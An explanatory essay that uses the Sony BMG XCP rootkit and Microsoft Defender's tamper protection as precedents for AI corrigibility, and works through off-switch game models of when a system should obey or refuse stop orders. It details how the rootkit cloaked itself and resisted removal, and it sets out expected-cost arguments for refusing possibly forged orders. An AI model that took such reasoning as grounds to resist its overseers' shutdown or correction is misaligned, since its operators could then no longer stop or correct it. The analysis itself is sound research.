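# Security Software That Resists Its Operators as a Precedent for Corrigibility Failures in AI

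## How did Sony BMG's copy protection resist removal in 2005?

In 2005, Sony BMG Music Entertainment sold music CDs that installed one of two copy-protection programs on Windows computers: XCP (eXtended Copy Protection), from the British company First 4 Internet, or MediaMax, from the Arizona company SunnComm. Both protected the label's music rather than the computer, so neither was security software in the sense that an antivirus program is. They still bear on corrigibility, a term from AI research for how readily a system lets its legitimate operators, the people with authority over it, stop or change it. It is debatable whether a program without aims of its own can count as a corrigibility failure, but few cases show so clearly how software can hide from a computer's owner and keep the owner from stopping or changing it.

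J. Alex Halderman and Edward Felten, computer scientists at Princeton, analyzed both programs. Their paper *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode* reports that XCP was on 52 titles and more than 4.7 million discs, and MediaMax on 37 Sony BMG titles and more than 20 million discs. (DRM, or digital rights management, is software that limits what buyers can do with a copyrighted work.) Those numbers come from a complaint by people suing the company, and the official ones differ. In a December 2006 settlement, online as the Arizona Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance or Discontinuance* (2018), the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia put XCP at about 5 million discs shipped and 3 million sold. They counted 6.9 million discs with MediaMax 5.0 and 10.3 million with the older MediaMax 3.0, on sale since 2003. These figures don't show how many computers were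 affected, since many buyers will have played the discs only on a stereo. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Spyware Scandal* (2006), the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found evidence of XCP on hundreds of thousands of systems, and perhaps millions, across 131 countries.

Sony BMG's music discs came with copy-protection software because the CD format ruled out simpler methods. Ordinary players read only plain audio, so encrypting the music would make a disc useless to most customers, and a computer can read whatever a player can. Odd disc layouts meant to confuse computers had not worked for long. That left software that runs on the buyer's own computer and interferes with copying. Felten and Halderman pointed out in *Digital Rights Management, Spyware, and Security* that such software offers the buyer nothing, so its designer must get it onto a computer whose owner does not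 want it and then keep it there. Spyware authors face the same two problems, and Felten and Halderman thought it no coincidence that two rival vendors ended up with spyware's methods. Tamper protection in current antivirus products also keeps software from being removed, but it does so on the owner's behalf.

### XCP

XCP relied on autorun, a Windows feature that started a program from a disc as soon as someone inserted it. The installer displayed a license agreement and, while the buyer read it, checked the running programs against a built-in list of nearly 200 copying applications. If it found one, it gave the buyer 30 seconds to close it and then ejected the disc. It also ejected the disc if the buyer refused the license. If the buyer accepted, it installed the full package on the hard drive. The agreement described only "a small proprietary software program" and did not mention that the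 software concealed itself or had no uninstaller.

Two of the components were filter drivers, which Windows lets developers insert between the operating system and a device to intercept commands. One sat on the CD drive and the other on the IDE channel, which connected PCs of the time to their drives. When iTunes or another ordinary player requested audio from an XCP disc, the drivers returned random noise. XCP's own player bypassed the drivers and let the buyer burn three copies, with the count stored in a hidden file.

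Another driver, `aries.sys`, hid XCP's components. It loaded early in the startup and ran in the kernel, the part of an operating system with full control of the machine. Programs get lists of files and running processes from the kernel through system calls, and Windows finds the code for each call in a table of pointers. Aries overwrote entries in that table so that its own code handled the calls first. It changed the results of four calls: one that lists the contents of a directory, one that creates or opens a file, one that reports on the state of the system (including its running processes), and one that lists entries in the registry, the Windows database of settings. Aries removed every item whose name began with `$sys$` from the results. If the name of the calling process also began with `$sys$`, Aries left the results unchanged, so XCP's own components received the complete listings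 that it withheld from the owner's tools.

Security researchers call this type of software a rootkit, after the kits that intruders on Unix systems used to keep their access and hide their activity. XCP also used misleading names. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint* (2007), one XCP service was named "Plug and Play Device Manager" and the cloak itself was named "Network Control Manager". Neither XCP nor MediaMax appeared in the Windows list of removable programs.

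An owner who got past the cloak still had to deal with the filter drivers. Windows does not start a device if the registry names a filter for it and the filter's file is missing. Deleting XCP's files, the obvious response to finding a rootkit, therefore disabled the CD drive, and if the IDE channel also failed, the computer might not start. The attorneys general recorded that some antivirus programs also disabled the drive when they tried to remove XCP. Halderman and Felten worked out that an owner could remove XCP safely by removing Aries, restarting, clearing the filter entries from the registry, and then deleting the services and files. They judged that a programmer could easily have turned these steps into a one-click tool, which means the danger came from the missing instructions rather than from removal itself. They listed the cloak and the lack of an uninstaller among the vendor's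 deliberate choices, but not the broken drives, which may have been a by-product of an ordinary Windows mechanism.

### How Russinovich found it

The first XCP discs went on sale in April 2005, and for about six months no security expert noticed the rootkit. According to MIT Technology Review, the first person to trace it was John Guarino, who repaired computers in Manhattan. That summer he kept finding the same strange files on customers' machines. When he deleted them, the CD drives stopped working, so he usually ended up reinstalling Windows. On September 30 he found the files on his own PC, a day after playing an album by the singer Amerie. He sent his logs to F-Secure, a security company in Helsinki, which contacted Sony on October 17.

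F-Secure was still holding back its report, waiting for an uninstaller, when Mark Russinovich made the matter public. He was a specialist in Windows internals who had helped to pioneer the table-patching technique in 1996. In late October he was testing RootkitRevealer, which compares the files Windows reports with those it reads directly from the disk and flags any difference. It flagged his own computer. His October 31 post, which Hettinga (2005) forwarded to a cryptography mailing list the same day in *Sony's "DRM" Rootkit*, describes how he traced the cause. His usual tools for finding startup programs turned up nothing. Using a kernel debugger, he found the altered table entries and traced them to Aries. When he gave a copy of Notepad a name beginning with `$sys$`, it vanished from view. Company names inside the hidden files led him to First 4 Internet, and from there to a Van Zant brothers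 album he had recently bought.

Russinovich then deleted the drivers and lost access to his CD drive. To restore it, he had to remove the leftover filter entries, which only the internal Local System account could modify. He reopened the registry editor under that account and removed them. He also noticed that XCP's drivers would load even in Safe Mode, the reduced startup used for repairs, so a fault in one of them could have blocked the usual way of fixing it. Few owners could have carried out the repair he made, and he warned that most people who came across the files would cripple their computers by deleting them.

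### Other programs under the same cloak

Aries hid any program whose name began with the right prefix, not just XCP's own files. This undermined an important rule of Windows security, that only a privileged user can install code in the kernel. A malicious program running with ordinary rights normally cannot install its own rootkit, but on a computer with XCP it could use Aries to hide, even from administrators.

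According to IEEE Spectrum's *Antipiracy Software Opens Door to Electronic Intruders*, the first malware that F-Secure saw exploiting the cloak appeared nine days after Russinovich's post. One early example, Stinx-E, let outsiders take over a computer through a chat network. Halderman and Felten knew of at least two such Trojan horses in circulation. The damage seems to have been modest, since Stinx-E did not spread far and the recall came before a serious epidemic could develop. Cheaters in the online game *World of Warcraft* also used the cloak to hide their tools from the game's monitoring.

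The cloak also made Windows less stable. Russinovich ran a test program that feeds random, invalid data to system functions. A clean copy of Windows returned errors, but a copy with Aries crashed. In a November 6 post that Microsoft (2005) keeps online, he wrote that the owner could not trace the crash to any program on the machine, and so could neither update the faulty driver nor remove it.

### MediaMax

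MediaMax installed itself even when the owner refused it, but it contained no rootkit. Felten and Halderman noted that its driver did not appear in the normal Windows screen for managing drivers, although someone who knew the driver's name could remove it by running one command and deleting one file.

When someone inserted a MediaMax disc, the installer copied a driver to the hard drive and started it before displaying the license. If the owner declined, the driver kept running until the computer shut down, and its file stayed on the drive permanently. Version 5.0 also copied parts of its music player before showing the license. Halderman and Felten measured almost twelve megabytes, while the attorneys general counted 13 files and 15.8 megabytes. At first the driver did not restart with the computer. But if someone declined the license on a version 5.0 disc and later inserted another MediaMax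 disc, the installer could set the driver to run at every startup. Halderman and Felten could not tell whether SunnComm had planned this or had never tested for it, but they called copying software before consent a clear choice.

Jesse Burns and Alex Stamos of iSEC Partners discovered that MediaMax version 5.0 gave every user of the computer permission to alter the program's files. Someone with a limited account could replace those files with hostile code. Because MediaMax's player needed high privileges, the next person to play a protected disc would probably run that code with almost complete control of the system. An administrator could correct the permissions by hand, but MediaMax refreshed its installed files each time a disc started up and made the permissions insecure again. This was the closest either program came to reversing a repair the owner had already made, and it happened through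 a routine update with no sign of hostile intent.

Halderman and Felten found a variant of the attack that affected even people who had refused the license. As soon as a disc was inserted, the installer checked the version of one of its own files in a way that ran code from that file. People who had declined the license would have assumed there was nothing on their machines to attack. SunnComm's first patch made the same check, so applying it could trigger the attack it was meant to prevent.

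### The uninstallers

XCP and MediaMax discs did not include an uninstaller. To get one for XCP, the owner had to fill in a web form with personal details, wait for an email, fill in a second form and install more software, then wait for another email containing a link. The uninstaller worked for a limited time and on only one computer. The software from the second form generated a code, sent it to the vendor's server and stored a copy in the registry, and the uninstaller ran only if it found the right code. If playing another XCP disc later reinstalled the software, the owner had to repeat the whole procedure. Halderman and Felten saw little explanation for this complexity other than to discourage people from removing the software.

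First 4 Internet replied that it needed an email address to send the tool. Russinovich was unconvinced, because the company was already offering a patch as an open download. He described the patch's problems on November 4 in a post now archived as Microsoft's *More on Sony* (2005). The patch removed the cloak but left the copy protection in place, and it installed newer versions of the copy-protection files without notice. It also unloaded the Aries driver while Windows was running, which could cause a crash. If one task has just entered the driver's code when the processor switches to a second task, and the second task removes the driver from memory, the first task resumes by executing whatever is now at that address, and Windows crashes. First 4 Internet called this "pure conjecture". Russinovich agreed that the chance was small but showed how it could happen, and he gave a safer method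 of deleting the driver's registry entry and restarting.

The full uninstallers put owners who requested them in more danger than owners who did nothing. Both vendors delivered them through ActiveX controls, small programs that a web page could install in Internet Explorer and then command. Matti Nikki, a Finnish student, noticed that XCP's control, CodeSupport, stayed on the computer afterward and that any website could give it instructions. On November 15, Halderman and Felten reported in *Sony's Web-Based Uninstaller Opens a Big Security Hole; Sony to Recall Discs* that CodeSupport would download and run code from any address it received, without checking that the code came from Sony BMG or First 4 Internet. They built a working demonstration and rated the risk far greater than that of the original rootkit. Requesting the uninstaller was enough to expose a computer, since CodeSupport arrived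 with the request form. SunnComm's control had the same flaw. Sony BMG offered safe replacements from December 4 for XCP and December 8 for MediaMax.

An ordinary download would have avoided all of this. Halderman and Felten conjecture, without citing any internal document, that the vendors rejected it because they wanted to be able to rewrite, modify or cancel the uninstaller later. Haste or poor judgment could also explain the choice of ActiveX. Haste is a less likely explanation for tying the tool to one machine, which took extra work, made things worse for the owner, and gave the vendor some control over each removal.

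### What the vendors and the label stood to gain

Halderman and Felten attribute the design to the companies' financial incentives. A record label could hope to slow copying between friends and perhaps to charge for extra uses, such as moving songs to a portable player, but not to keep its songs off file-sharing networks, where one unprotected copy was enough for a song to spread. The vendor was paid to serve the label's aims, so to that extent their interests aligned.

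The vendors' interests then diverged from Sony BMG's. First 4 Internet and SunnComm were start-ups with few assets and little reputation, so they had much less to lose from a security disaster than Sony BMG did. They also had their own reason to spread the software. Once installed on a computer, it could control the discs of any label that licensed it, so a larger installed base made the product more attractive to other labels. A vendor would therefore install the software more aggressively and accept more risk than the label would have wanted, and a label that did not fully understand the technology would be unable to object.

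This account is persuasive about why the discs were made as they were, but it explains less about the label's conduct after F-Secure's warning. Santeri Kangas, F-Secure's research director, told MIT Technology Review that the only real solution was to stop shipping this version of XCP, "something they clearly didn't want to do". He recalled that First 4 Internet planned to release a version without the rootkit in 2006, leave the discs already sold where they were, and give an uninstaller to customers who asked. InternetNews' *Digging Out Sony's DRM Rootkit* also reports that the company was working on a version without the rootkit method before the scandal was over. By then the label could no longer claim to be unaware of the risk. The security expert Bruce Schneier went further and put most of the blame on Sony BMG from the start, for buying a "magic bullet" without asking what it did.

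### What Sony BMG said in its defense

Thomas Hesse, who ran Sony BMG's global digital business, regarded casual copying as a serious threat and blamed the ripping and burning of CDs for two-thirds of all piracy. In a National Public Radio interview on November 4, he objected to the words malware, spyware and rootkit. He said most people "don't even know what a rootkit is" and asked why they should care about it. BetaNews' *Sony President* (2005) also reports that he said the software gathered no information about users and only restricted the burning of unprotected MP3 files.

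The part about information was at best half right. Russinovich captured the network traffic and found that the player contacted a Sony server at startup and sent an identifier for the disc. First 4 Internet replied that the player was only checking for new banner images and that communication was one-way. But each request gave Sony the disc's identifier and the computer's internet address, whether or not Sony used them, and the license did not mention this. Russinovich doubted that Sony was using the data. An outside privacy audit, which the attorneys general cite, later confirmed that the company had not used the banners to collect personal information or monitor listening.

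Sony BMG's spokesman Cory Shields said the company had wanted consumer-friendly technology and had never meant to create a problem. Its lawyer Jeffrey Cunard promised on November 18 that the company would test any future copy protection and disclose it to buyers. Neither statement addressed the objection that Stewart Baker, an assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, had raised with the industry a week earlier, that "it's your intellectual property, [but] it's not your computer".

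### The recall and the settlements

On November 11 Sony BMG said it would stop making discs with XCP, and on November 14 it announced that it would exchange those it had sold. Schneier, in *Real Story of the Rogue Rootkit*, says it was also pulling the discs from stores, though investigators for New York's attorney general still found some on sale late that month. Microsoft decided to treat the cloaking component as malware, and Garms, writing for its anti-malware team in *Sony DRM Rootkit*, announced that the company's security tools would detect and remove it. In May 2006 a federal court approved a class-action settlement that gave each owner of an XCP disc a clean replacement, free downloads and $7.50.

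Sony BMG settled with the states in December 2006, paying them $4.25 million and promising refunds of $25 to $175 to people whose CD drives had stopped working. It abandoned XCP and agreed to make no more MediaMax discs and to have an independent expert test any later copy protection before release. Under the terms on removal, the company could no longer hide files from the operating system's ordinary tools, its software had to appear in the Windows list of removable programs, and its licenses could not forbid buyers to delete the files.

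The FTC announced similar terms in January 2007 and made them final that June. Its *Decision and Order* (2007) barred Sony BMG from installing copy protection that keeps a consumer from readily finding or removing it. The company also had to obtain on-screen consent before installing anything, provide a reasonable and effective uninstaller, and reimburse consumers up to $150 for repairing damage caused by trying to remove XCP. The order defined uninstalling to include restoring whatever the software had altered, though a record of how many copies the buyer had made could remain. The order runs until at least June 28, 2027. Sony BMG admitted no wrongdoing in either settlement.

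Neither settlement banned restrictive copy protection. The Los Angeles Times complained in *Rootkits Be Gone* (2007) that a label could still sell a disc that would not play on a PC until the buyer accepted software disabling some of the PC's functions, as long as the packaging gave notice. People who wanted to remove such software themselves also faced US copyright law, which made it illegal to circumvent copy protection and had no exception for protection that was doing harm. Perzanowski and Mulligan (2007), in *The Magnificence of the Disaster*, urged Congress to create permanent exemptions for security research and for distributing removal tools.

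When the states settled, the recall had also left about 3 million XCP discs unreturned, and a music CD lasts for decades. Halderman and Felten had predicted that people would still be putting the discs into computers years later, and gave 2026 as an example. They expected later versions of Windows to switch off autorun, which would incidentally make both programs harmless. They also suggested giving the software an expiry date, after which it would make itself inert. This would cost a label little, because they expected nearly all the revenue from a disc to come within three years of its sale, and later pressings could carry a later date.

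As an alternative, they examined forcing updates by locking the music until the owner accepted a new version. Neither First 4 Internet nor SunnComm tried this approach, which could lock buyers out permanently if the vendor went bankrupt and its server disappeared. An expiry date needs no server and works even if the owner never learns that the software is there.

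## Why does security software refuse orders from administrators, and when is that right?

Unlike Sony BMG's copy protection, the tamper protection in antivirus products is meant to serve the computer's owner. It stops programs and people, even people with full rights over the machine, from switching off or altering its security software. A corrigible system lets its legitimate operators stop, change or replace it without resistance or deception. Tamper protection appears to do the opposite, but the case for it is that an order typed on a computer does not show whether a legitimate operator gave it.

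### Why a local administrator's order proves little

A local administrator account carries full rights over one computer, and Windows gives those rights to anyone logged in to the account and any program running under it. Intruders therefore try to get hold of such an account early, and many then switch off the machine's defenses before they steal or encrypt anything. Microsoft points out that they are after something larger than the single device, such as a ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt an organization's files and demand payment.

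Attackers now commonly get in by stealing a legitimate user's access. Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the network company Cisco, found that ransomware attackers in 2025 mostly targeted "the person who holds the key rather than the lock itself". It advises security teams to watch for unexpected use of built-in administrative tools, which both employees and intruders use to move between machines. Apostol's *Kaspersky 2026 Ransomware Report Details Shifting Threats* reports that the security company Kaspersky found attackers increasingly using tools made to disable endpoint security, the software that watches for attacks on individual computers and blocks them, even though the share of organizations hit by ransomware fell in 2025.

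Legitimate orders to switch off protection are also rare. When Microsoft (2019) introduced tamper protection, it wrote that real-time scanning "should rarely, if ever, be disabled". If administrators almost never have a good reason to give an order, even a few intruders can account for a large share of the times it is given. A thousand legitimate commands from an account to install printers and update programs would be little evidence that its one command to stop the antivirus was legitimate.

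### What Microsoft Defender locks, and who holds the key

Microsoft Defender Antivirus comes with Windows, and organizations manage it through a paid service, Defender for Endpoint. Microsoft's *Protect security settings with tamper protection* lists what the feature locks. Real-time scanning, behavior monitoring, cloud protection and the checking of files from the internet stay on. Defender also keeps receiving content updates (new detection rules or data that leave the program's code unchanged), scanning archives, notifying the user and acting automatically on threats it detects. On some centrally managed machines, tamper protection also locks the exclusions, the list of items the antivirus skips.

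The lock on automatic action matters most for correction. When Defender treats a harmless file as hostile (a false positive), the obvious local remedies are to stop it from acting on detections or to exempt the file. Tamper protection blocks the first remedy and, where it covers exclusions, the second. The person at the machine may be right about the file and still have to ask someone else to make the change.

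Security staff with a suitable role can turn tamper protection on or off for the whole organization from Microsoft's Defender portal, a central web console. They can also use Intune, Microsoft's cloud service for managing devices, or Configuration Manager, another of its management tools. Both tools can apply the protection to chosen groups and exempt particular devices, and Microsoft notes that their policies can override the portal's setting. A local administrator on a managed device has no equivalent control. Microsoft explained in its 2019 announcement that if local administrators cannot change the setting, neither can a malicious program or person who has taken over their rights.

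Security software has to verify that an order came from the console. Dark Reading's *Tamper Protection Arrives for Microsoft Defender ATP* describes how Microsoft's servers digitally sign a tamper protection policy after an administrator enables it in Intune. Each device then verifies the signature, so a program on the device cannot simply write its own policy. Rights over the machine therefore no longer include authority over its defenses, as they do in ordinary Windows administration.

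Home computers have no security team, so they work differently. Microsoft's *Prevent changes to security settings with Tamper Protection* says that an administrator can still change the protected settings in the Windows Security app, but other apps cannot. An administrator's use of that app is enough to authorize a change. Tamper protection is on by default for unmanaged devices, so it turns on when an organization removes a device from Defender for Endpoint. The settings are therefore protected even after the organization stops managing the device.

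### Changes that appear to succeed

Defender does not always notify the administrator when it blocks a change. Microsoft warns that changes to protected settings "might appear to succeed" even though tamper protection has blocked them. Defender ignores such changes when they come through Group Policy, the Windows system for sending settings to an organization's computers. A script that tries to change the protected registry entries gets no error message, though Defender logs the attempt.

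Microsoft attributes this to compatibility. Management tools and installation scripts often change many settings in one run, and an unexpected error could halt the rest of the job or interfere with another company's security product. The explanation is plausible, but the silence can mislead administrators. An administrator who believes a scanning feature is off, and sees that a program still fails, will look for the fault somewhere else. The confusion can be worse on Windows Server 2016, where the Settings app does not accurately show the state of real-time protection while tamper protection is on.

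This is the part of Defender's design that comes closest to the deception that corrigibility rules out. It differs from the Sony cloak in important ways, because Microsoft documents the behavior, an administrator can view the protected settings, and a standard command reports whether tamper protection is on. Defender also raises an alert in the security team's portal when it detects tampering, so the team can investigate and compare the attempt with events on other machines. If the blocked change came from an honest administrator, the alert reaches people who can unlock the device. Returning a clear refusal to the administrator as well would serve corrigibility better, but it would break some of the scripts that Microsoft wanted to protect.

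### Troubleshooting mode

Microsoft provides a temporary exception, called troubleshooting mode, for cases where the lock interferes with legitimate work. Microsoft's examples include performance problems and false positives that block an application. The mode is available only to organizations and is off by default. Someone with permission to manage security settings has to turn it on from the device's page in the Defender portal, and the command can take up to 15 minutes to reach the device.

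A local administrator with the appropriate permissions can then change settings that policy normally locks, including tamper protection, but cannot turn off Defender Antivirus altogether or uninstall it. The mode lasts four hours. A device can spend no more than eight hours a day in it, and the organization cannot raise that limit.

Defender records the settings just before the mode begins and just before it expires, and it keeps the operational logs from in between. These records stay on the device until an administrator collects them. The user sees a notice when the mode starts, shortly before it ends and when it is over. The device's timeline in the portal also shows the start and finish, so an intruder who managed to trigger the mode would leave a visible trail.

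When troubleshooting mode ends after four hours, the settings that policy controls return to their earlier values and become read-only again. This protects the organization if an administrator forgets to turn a feature back on, but it also undoes a good repair made only on the device. The mode is therefore suited to finding a fault, and a lasting fix has to come through the organization's central policy. A new central policy that reaches the device during troubleshooting mode doesn't take effect until the mode ends, and updates to Defender's platform also wait until then.

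Organizations that rely on Group Policy can make a permanent change by temporarily turning tamper protection off, changing the settings, and turning it on again. Microsoft warns that this carries security risks and does not work on devices that are offline while protection is off. Those devices come back online with their old settings still locked. Troubleshooting mode cannot help until they reconnect, because the command to start it also comes from the portal.

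### The cost of obeying and the cost of refusing

A short calculation shows when refusal makes sense. Let q be the chance that an order to stop is forged, F the cost of obeying a forged order, and G the cost of refusing a genuine one. Obeying has an expected cost of qF, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − q)G. Obeying is better when qF is less than (1 − q)G, which rearranges to

q < G / (G + F).

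Suppose a forged stop order would let an intruder do $10 million of damage, while refusing a genuine one would cost $1 million in lost work. Refusing all stop orders is then better than obeying them all if more than 1/11 of them, or about 9.1%, are forged. If 20% are forged, obeying costs an average of $2 million per order and refusing costs $800,000, so refusal is better even though four in five orders are genuine.

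Suppose the software adds an authentication check that passes 1% of forgeries and 98% of genuine orders. Of every 1,000 orders, 2 of the 200 forgeries and 784 of the 800 genuine orders get through. The chance that an order that passes is forged is therefore 2/786, or about 0.25%, which is far below the threshold, so the software should obey the orders that pass. It should refuse the other 214, of which 198 are forged.

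The check lowers the average cost to $36,000 per order, of which $20,000 comes from forgeries that pass and $16,000 from genuine orders that fail. It rejects 2% of genuine orders, or 16 in every 1,000 orders overall, and each rejection leaves a legitimate operator unable to stop the software. Those operators need a second route, but it also gives every forger a second try. The table compares the possibilities, assuming the second route's errors are independent of the first's.

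| Rule | Average cost of obeyed forgeries | Average cost of refused genuine orders | Total per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey every order | $2,000,000 | $0 | $2,000,000 |
| Refuse every order | $0 | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Obey orders that pass the check | $20,000 | $16,000 | $36,000 |
| Add a second route of equal quality | $39,800 | $320 | $40,120 |
| Add a stricter second route, which passes 0.1% of forgeries and 90% of genuine orders | $21,980 | $1,600 | $23,580 |

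A second route no stricter than the first makes things slightly worse here, because the extra forged orders it lets through do more harm than the rescued orders prevent. A stricter route helps even though it turns away one honest operator in ten. It can be slow or inconvenient, since few people need it.

These results depend on G, which varies with the situation. Refusing an order to pause a healthy antivirus program may waste an afternoon's work. If the program is blocking a hospital's own systems, refusal could do more harm than a break-in. With F still at $10 million, raising G from $1 million to $10 million increases the threshold for obeying from 9.1% to 50%. The second route of equal quality also becomes worthwhile once G exceeds about $1.26 million.

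### The Off-Switch Game

The calculation so far considers only whether the order is authentic. A human's order to stop can also carry information about whether the system is doing something wrong. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model based on that idea to examine when a machine would leave its off switch alone, given that being switched off usually prevents it from reaching its goal.

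The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human; propose the action and wait, leaving the human free to switch it off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot's goal is to produce value for the human, but only she knows for certain whether the action would help or harm her.

Consider a robot that can take an action equally likely to be worth +10 or −8. Acting at once is worth 1 on average (half of 10 minus half of 8). If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action when it is worth +10 and presses the off switch when it is worth −8, which makes the outcome worth 0. Waiting is therefore worth 5 on average (half of 10 plus half of 0). The robot gains 4 by leaving the switch working, which is exactly the expected harm that the human prevents.

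Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the alternatives when the human is rational, and is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. The advantage comes from the robot's uncertainty. If it were sure that the action was worth +10, waiting for a perfectly rational human would also yield 10, so waiting would gain nothing. If the human wrongly pressed the switch 5% of the time, the value of waiting would fall to 9.5, and the robot would do better to bypass her. The paper gives the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch.

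*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later extended the result to any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Neither version includes an impostor at the switch, but one is easy to add.

Suppose a forger controls the switch with probability q and always presses it. Waiting is then worth 5(1 − q). At q = 20% that is 4, well above the value of 1 for acting at once, and waiting remains better until q reaches 80%. The forger's press resembles what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call lightning, a shutdown unrelated to whether the action is good. It blocks some good actions but does not make the human's genuine presses less informative.

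The threshold is the same if the robot decides only after someone has pressed the switch. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that a request to shut down should itself make an agent more inclined to stop, because human interference is a credible sign that something may go badly wrong. In the example, if there are no forgers, a press makes it certain that the action is harmful. When q is 20%, a press raises the chance of harm from 50% to 83%, and the robot should stop. When q is 80%, a press raises the chance only to 56%, and continuing and stopping are worth the same.

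The 80% threshold is much higher than the 9.1% in the earlier calculation mainly because a forged stop does less harm in the Off-Switch Game, where only the benefit of one action is lost. When the system defends a network, an intruder can do further damage while it is stopped. If that damage is 20 on the game's scale, waiting is worth 5(1 − q) − 20q, and it beats acting only while q is below 16%. If a forger can also approve harmful actions, the threshold drops to 44% even without the further damage, because waiting is then worth 5 − 9q.

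*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) models a network defender in a related game. The defender faces an adversary and can either choose between two moves itself or ask a human, who sees the adversary's move. If the human is rational and shares the defender's interests, some uncertainty about the payoffs is enough to make asking worthwhile. If the human answers at random, asking is never better than the best independent move. If the human reliably picks the worse move, the defender never asks, however uncertain it is. Refusing to ask is reasonable when an intruder has taken over the overseer's account, but dangerous when the defender wrongly concludes that this has happened.

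The original argument also holds in full only if waiting carries no penalty. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier result by Freedman and Gleave that the off-switch game's main conclusions require human feedback without such a penalty. In the +10 or −8 example, acting at once is better if the delay lowers the payoff by more than 4. A loss of that size is realistic because an attack can spread through a network while an analyst reads an alert. Dable-Heath and colleagues add that a defender which asks before every move is no longer autonomous in any useful sense, and they leave open how to limit the questions to critical cases.

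### When the defender knows more than its overseer

In the original game, the human knows everything that matters. A real defender may be watching thousands of machines, and the person who tells it to stop may have seen only one of them. Garber and colleagues studied what happens when each side has information the other lacks. In their example, an assistant program helps a user delete files. The user knows which of two operating system versions she has, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code suits the older or the newer version. All four combinations are equally likely.

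| | Code for the older version | Code for the newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Older system | +3 | −5 |
| Newer system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the user does best to refuse on the older system and approve on the newer one, for an average result of 1. If the assistant runs the older code without asking and waits only with the newer code, the average rises to 1.75. Running the older code on a newer system loses only 1, while asking first would lose the +3 on older systems, because the user would refuse. The best joint plan therefore bypasses the user half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and both sides want the same outcome.

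Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the human more information, but not all of it, makes the assistant defer less. If the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, though, the human can safely make every decision. This is a reason for a network defender to send its evidence along with its alerts, so that the operator deciding whether to stop it has the same information it does.

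*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent a small set of separate utilities instead of relying on uncertainty to make it defer, and proves that these utilities guarantee corrigibility in an adapted version of Garber's game. The design counts an off switch as functional only if the agent is actually off after it waits and receives the human's order to stop. A button that appears to work while the software keeps running would fail this test. However, the game has an assistant and a human but no one who forges orders, so the proof does not settle whose order the switch should accept.

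### A faulty defender also misjudges the order

All these calculations depend on a sound estimate of q, which a defender that needs correcting may not have. The most common reason to stop security software in a hurry is that it has mistaken legitimate activity for an attack. The same mistake can make the order to stop look like part of the attack, making the software's refusals least reliable when the operator most needs it to obey.

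Suppose a bad detection rule makes security software mistake a company's own maintenance for an intrusion. The software starts blocking important systems, and an administrator orders it to stop. Only 2% of such orders are forged, but the software's estimate is 50%. Obeying a forged order would cost $10 million, and refusing a genuine one would cost $5 million because the business is at a standstill. The true expected cost is $200,000 for obeying and $4.9 million for refusing. With its 50% estimate, the software calculates $5 million for obeying and $2.5 million for refusing, so it refuses. It is right to choose the lower expected cost, but its estimate is wrong because of the same fault the administrator was trying to fix.

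*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines the general version of this problem. Its robot uses a human's orders to infer what she wants, then does whatever best fits that inference, even if it differs from her latest order. With an accurate model of what she wants, the robot does at least as well as one that obeys blindly, and better whenever she makes mistakes. But in simulations where the model left out some of the things she cared about, the robot obeyed less often than it should have. In some cases it left her worse off than blind obedience would have, a loss which Milli and colleagues call "rebellion regret".

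Leaving relevant considerations out of a robot's model can rule out obedience entirely. Milli and colleagues proved that such a robot carries out an order only if some set of preferences within its model would make that order the best choice. Security software whose model counted only blocked attacks could not represent a good reason for switching off, so it would treat every stop order as an error or a forgery. Adding irrelevant considerations did much less harm and made the robot more obedient. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring toward a richer model and toward obedience.

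They also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeyed its first ten orders and checked how often its own model would have led it to do the same. A model with no important gaps should nearly always agree with a human's first order, so frequent disagreement suggests that something is missing, and the robot then continues to obey. In the simulations, this recovered much of the loss. The safeguard transfers poorly to security software, because an intruder could be the one giving the early orders, and software that was sound during its trial period can receive a faulty update years later.

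Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already warned that a system overconfident about the value of its actions will be hard to correct, and that one with too little confidence will be ineffective. Making security software permanently doubtful of its own judgment would therefore not solve the problem. It would give more control to people who forge orders as well as to the real operators, and it would not repair the particular judgment that the fault has distorted.

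### Checking authority outside the defender

A more promising reply is to stop having the software that looks for attacks estimate whether an order is genuine. A separate system would establish who gave the order and whether that person had the right to, and the security software would carry out any order that passed. Microsoft's arrangement largely works this way. Staff roles in a central service determine who can unlock a device, and the device verifies a signature.

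An outside check helps less if the defender may combine the result with its own suspicions. Take the earlier authentication check, with the original costs of $10 million and $1 million. A defender that starts out 50% sure an order is forged should fall to about 1% once the order passes, so it obeys. If a fault has made it 95% sure, the same result lowers that only to about 16%, which is still above the 9.1% threshold, so it refuses. It will refuse even an order that passes if it starts out more than about 91% sure of a forgery. Answering the objection therefore requires the defender to obey a valid order whatever it has concluded about the rest of the network.

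A binding rule makes the outside system a better target for attackers. Cisco Talos reports that attackers in 2025 went after management platforms to widen the effect of a single break-in. In March 2026, intruders attacked Stryker, a medical equipment maker in Michigan. *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices* (McCann, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said they used the company's own management service to erase thousands of its devices. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Handala, an Iranian hacktivist group, claimed the attack and said it had erased more than 200,000 systems, a figure that may be inflated.

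Intune is also one of the consoles from which an organization can turn off tamper protection. An intruder who controls it can send orders with valid credentials, and those orders will pass the signature check on each device. Centralizing authority makes orders harder to forge, but a successful forgery can do much more damage. A stolen console account can endanger every machine, whereas a local administrator's stolen password endangers one at a time.

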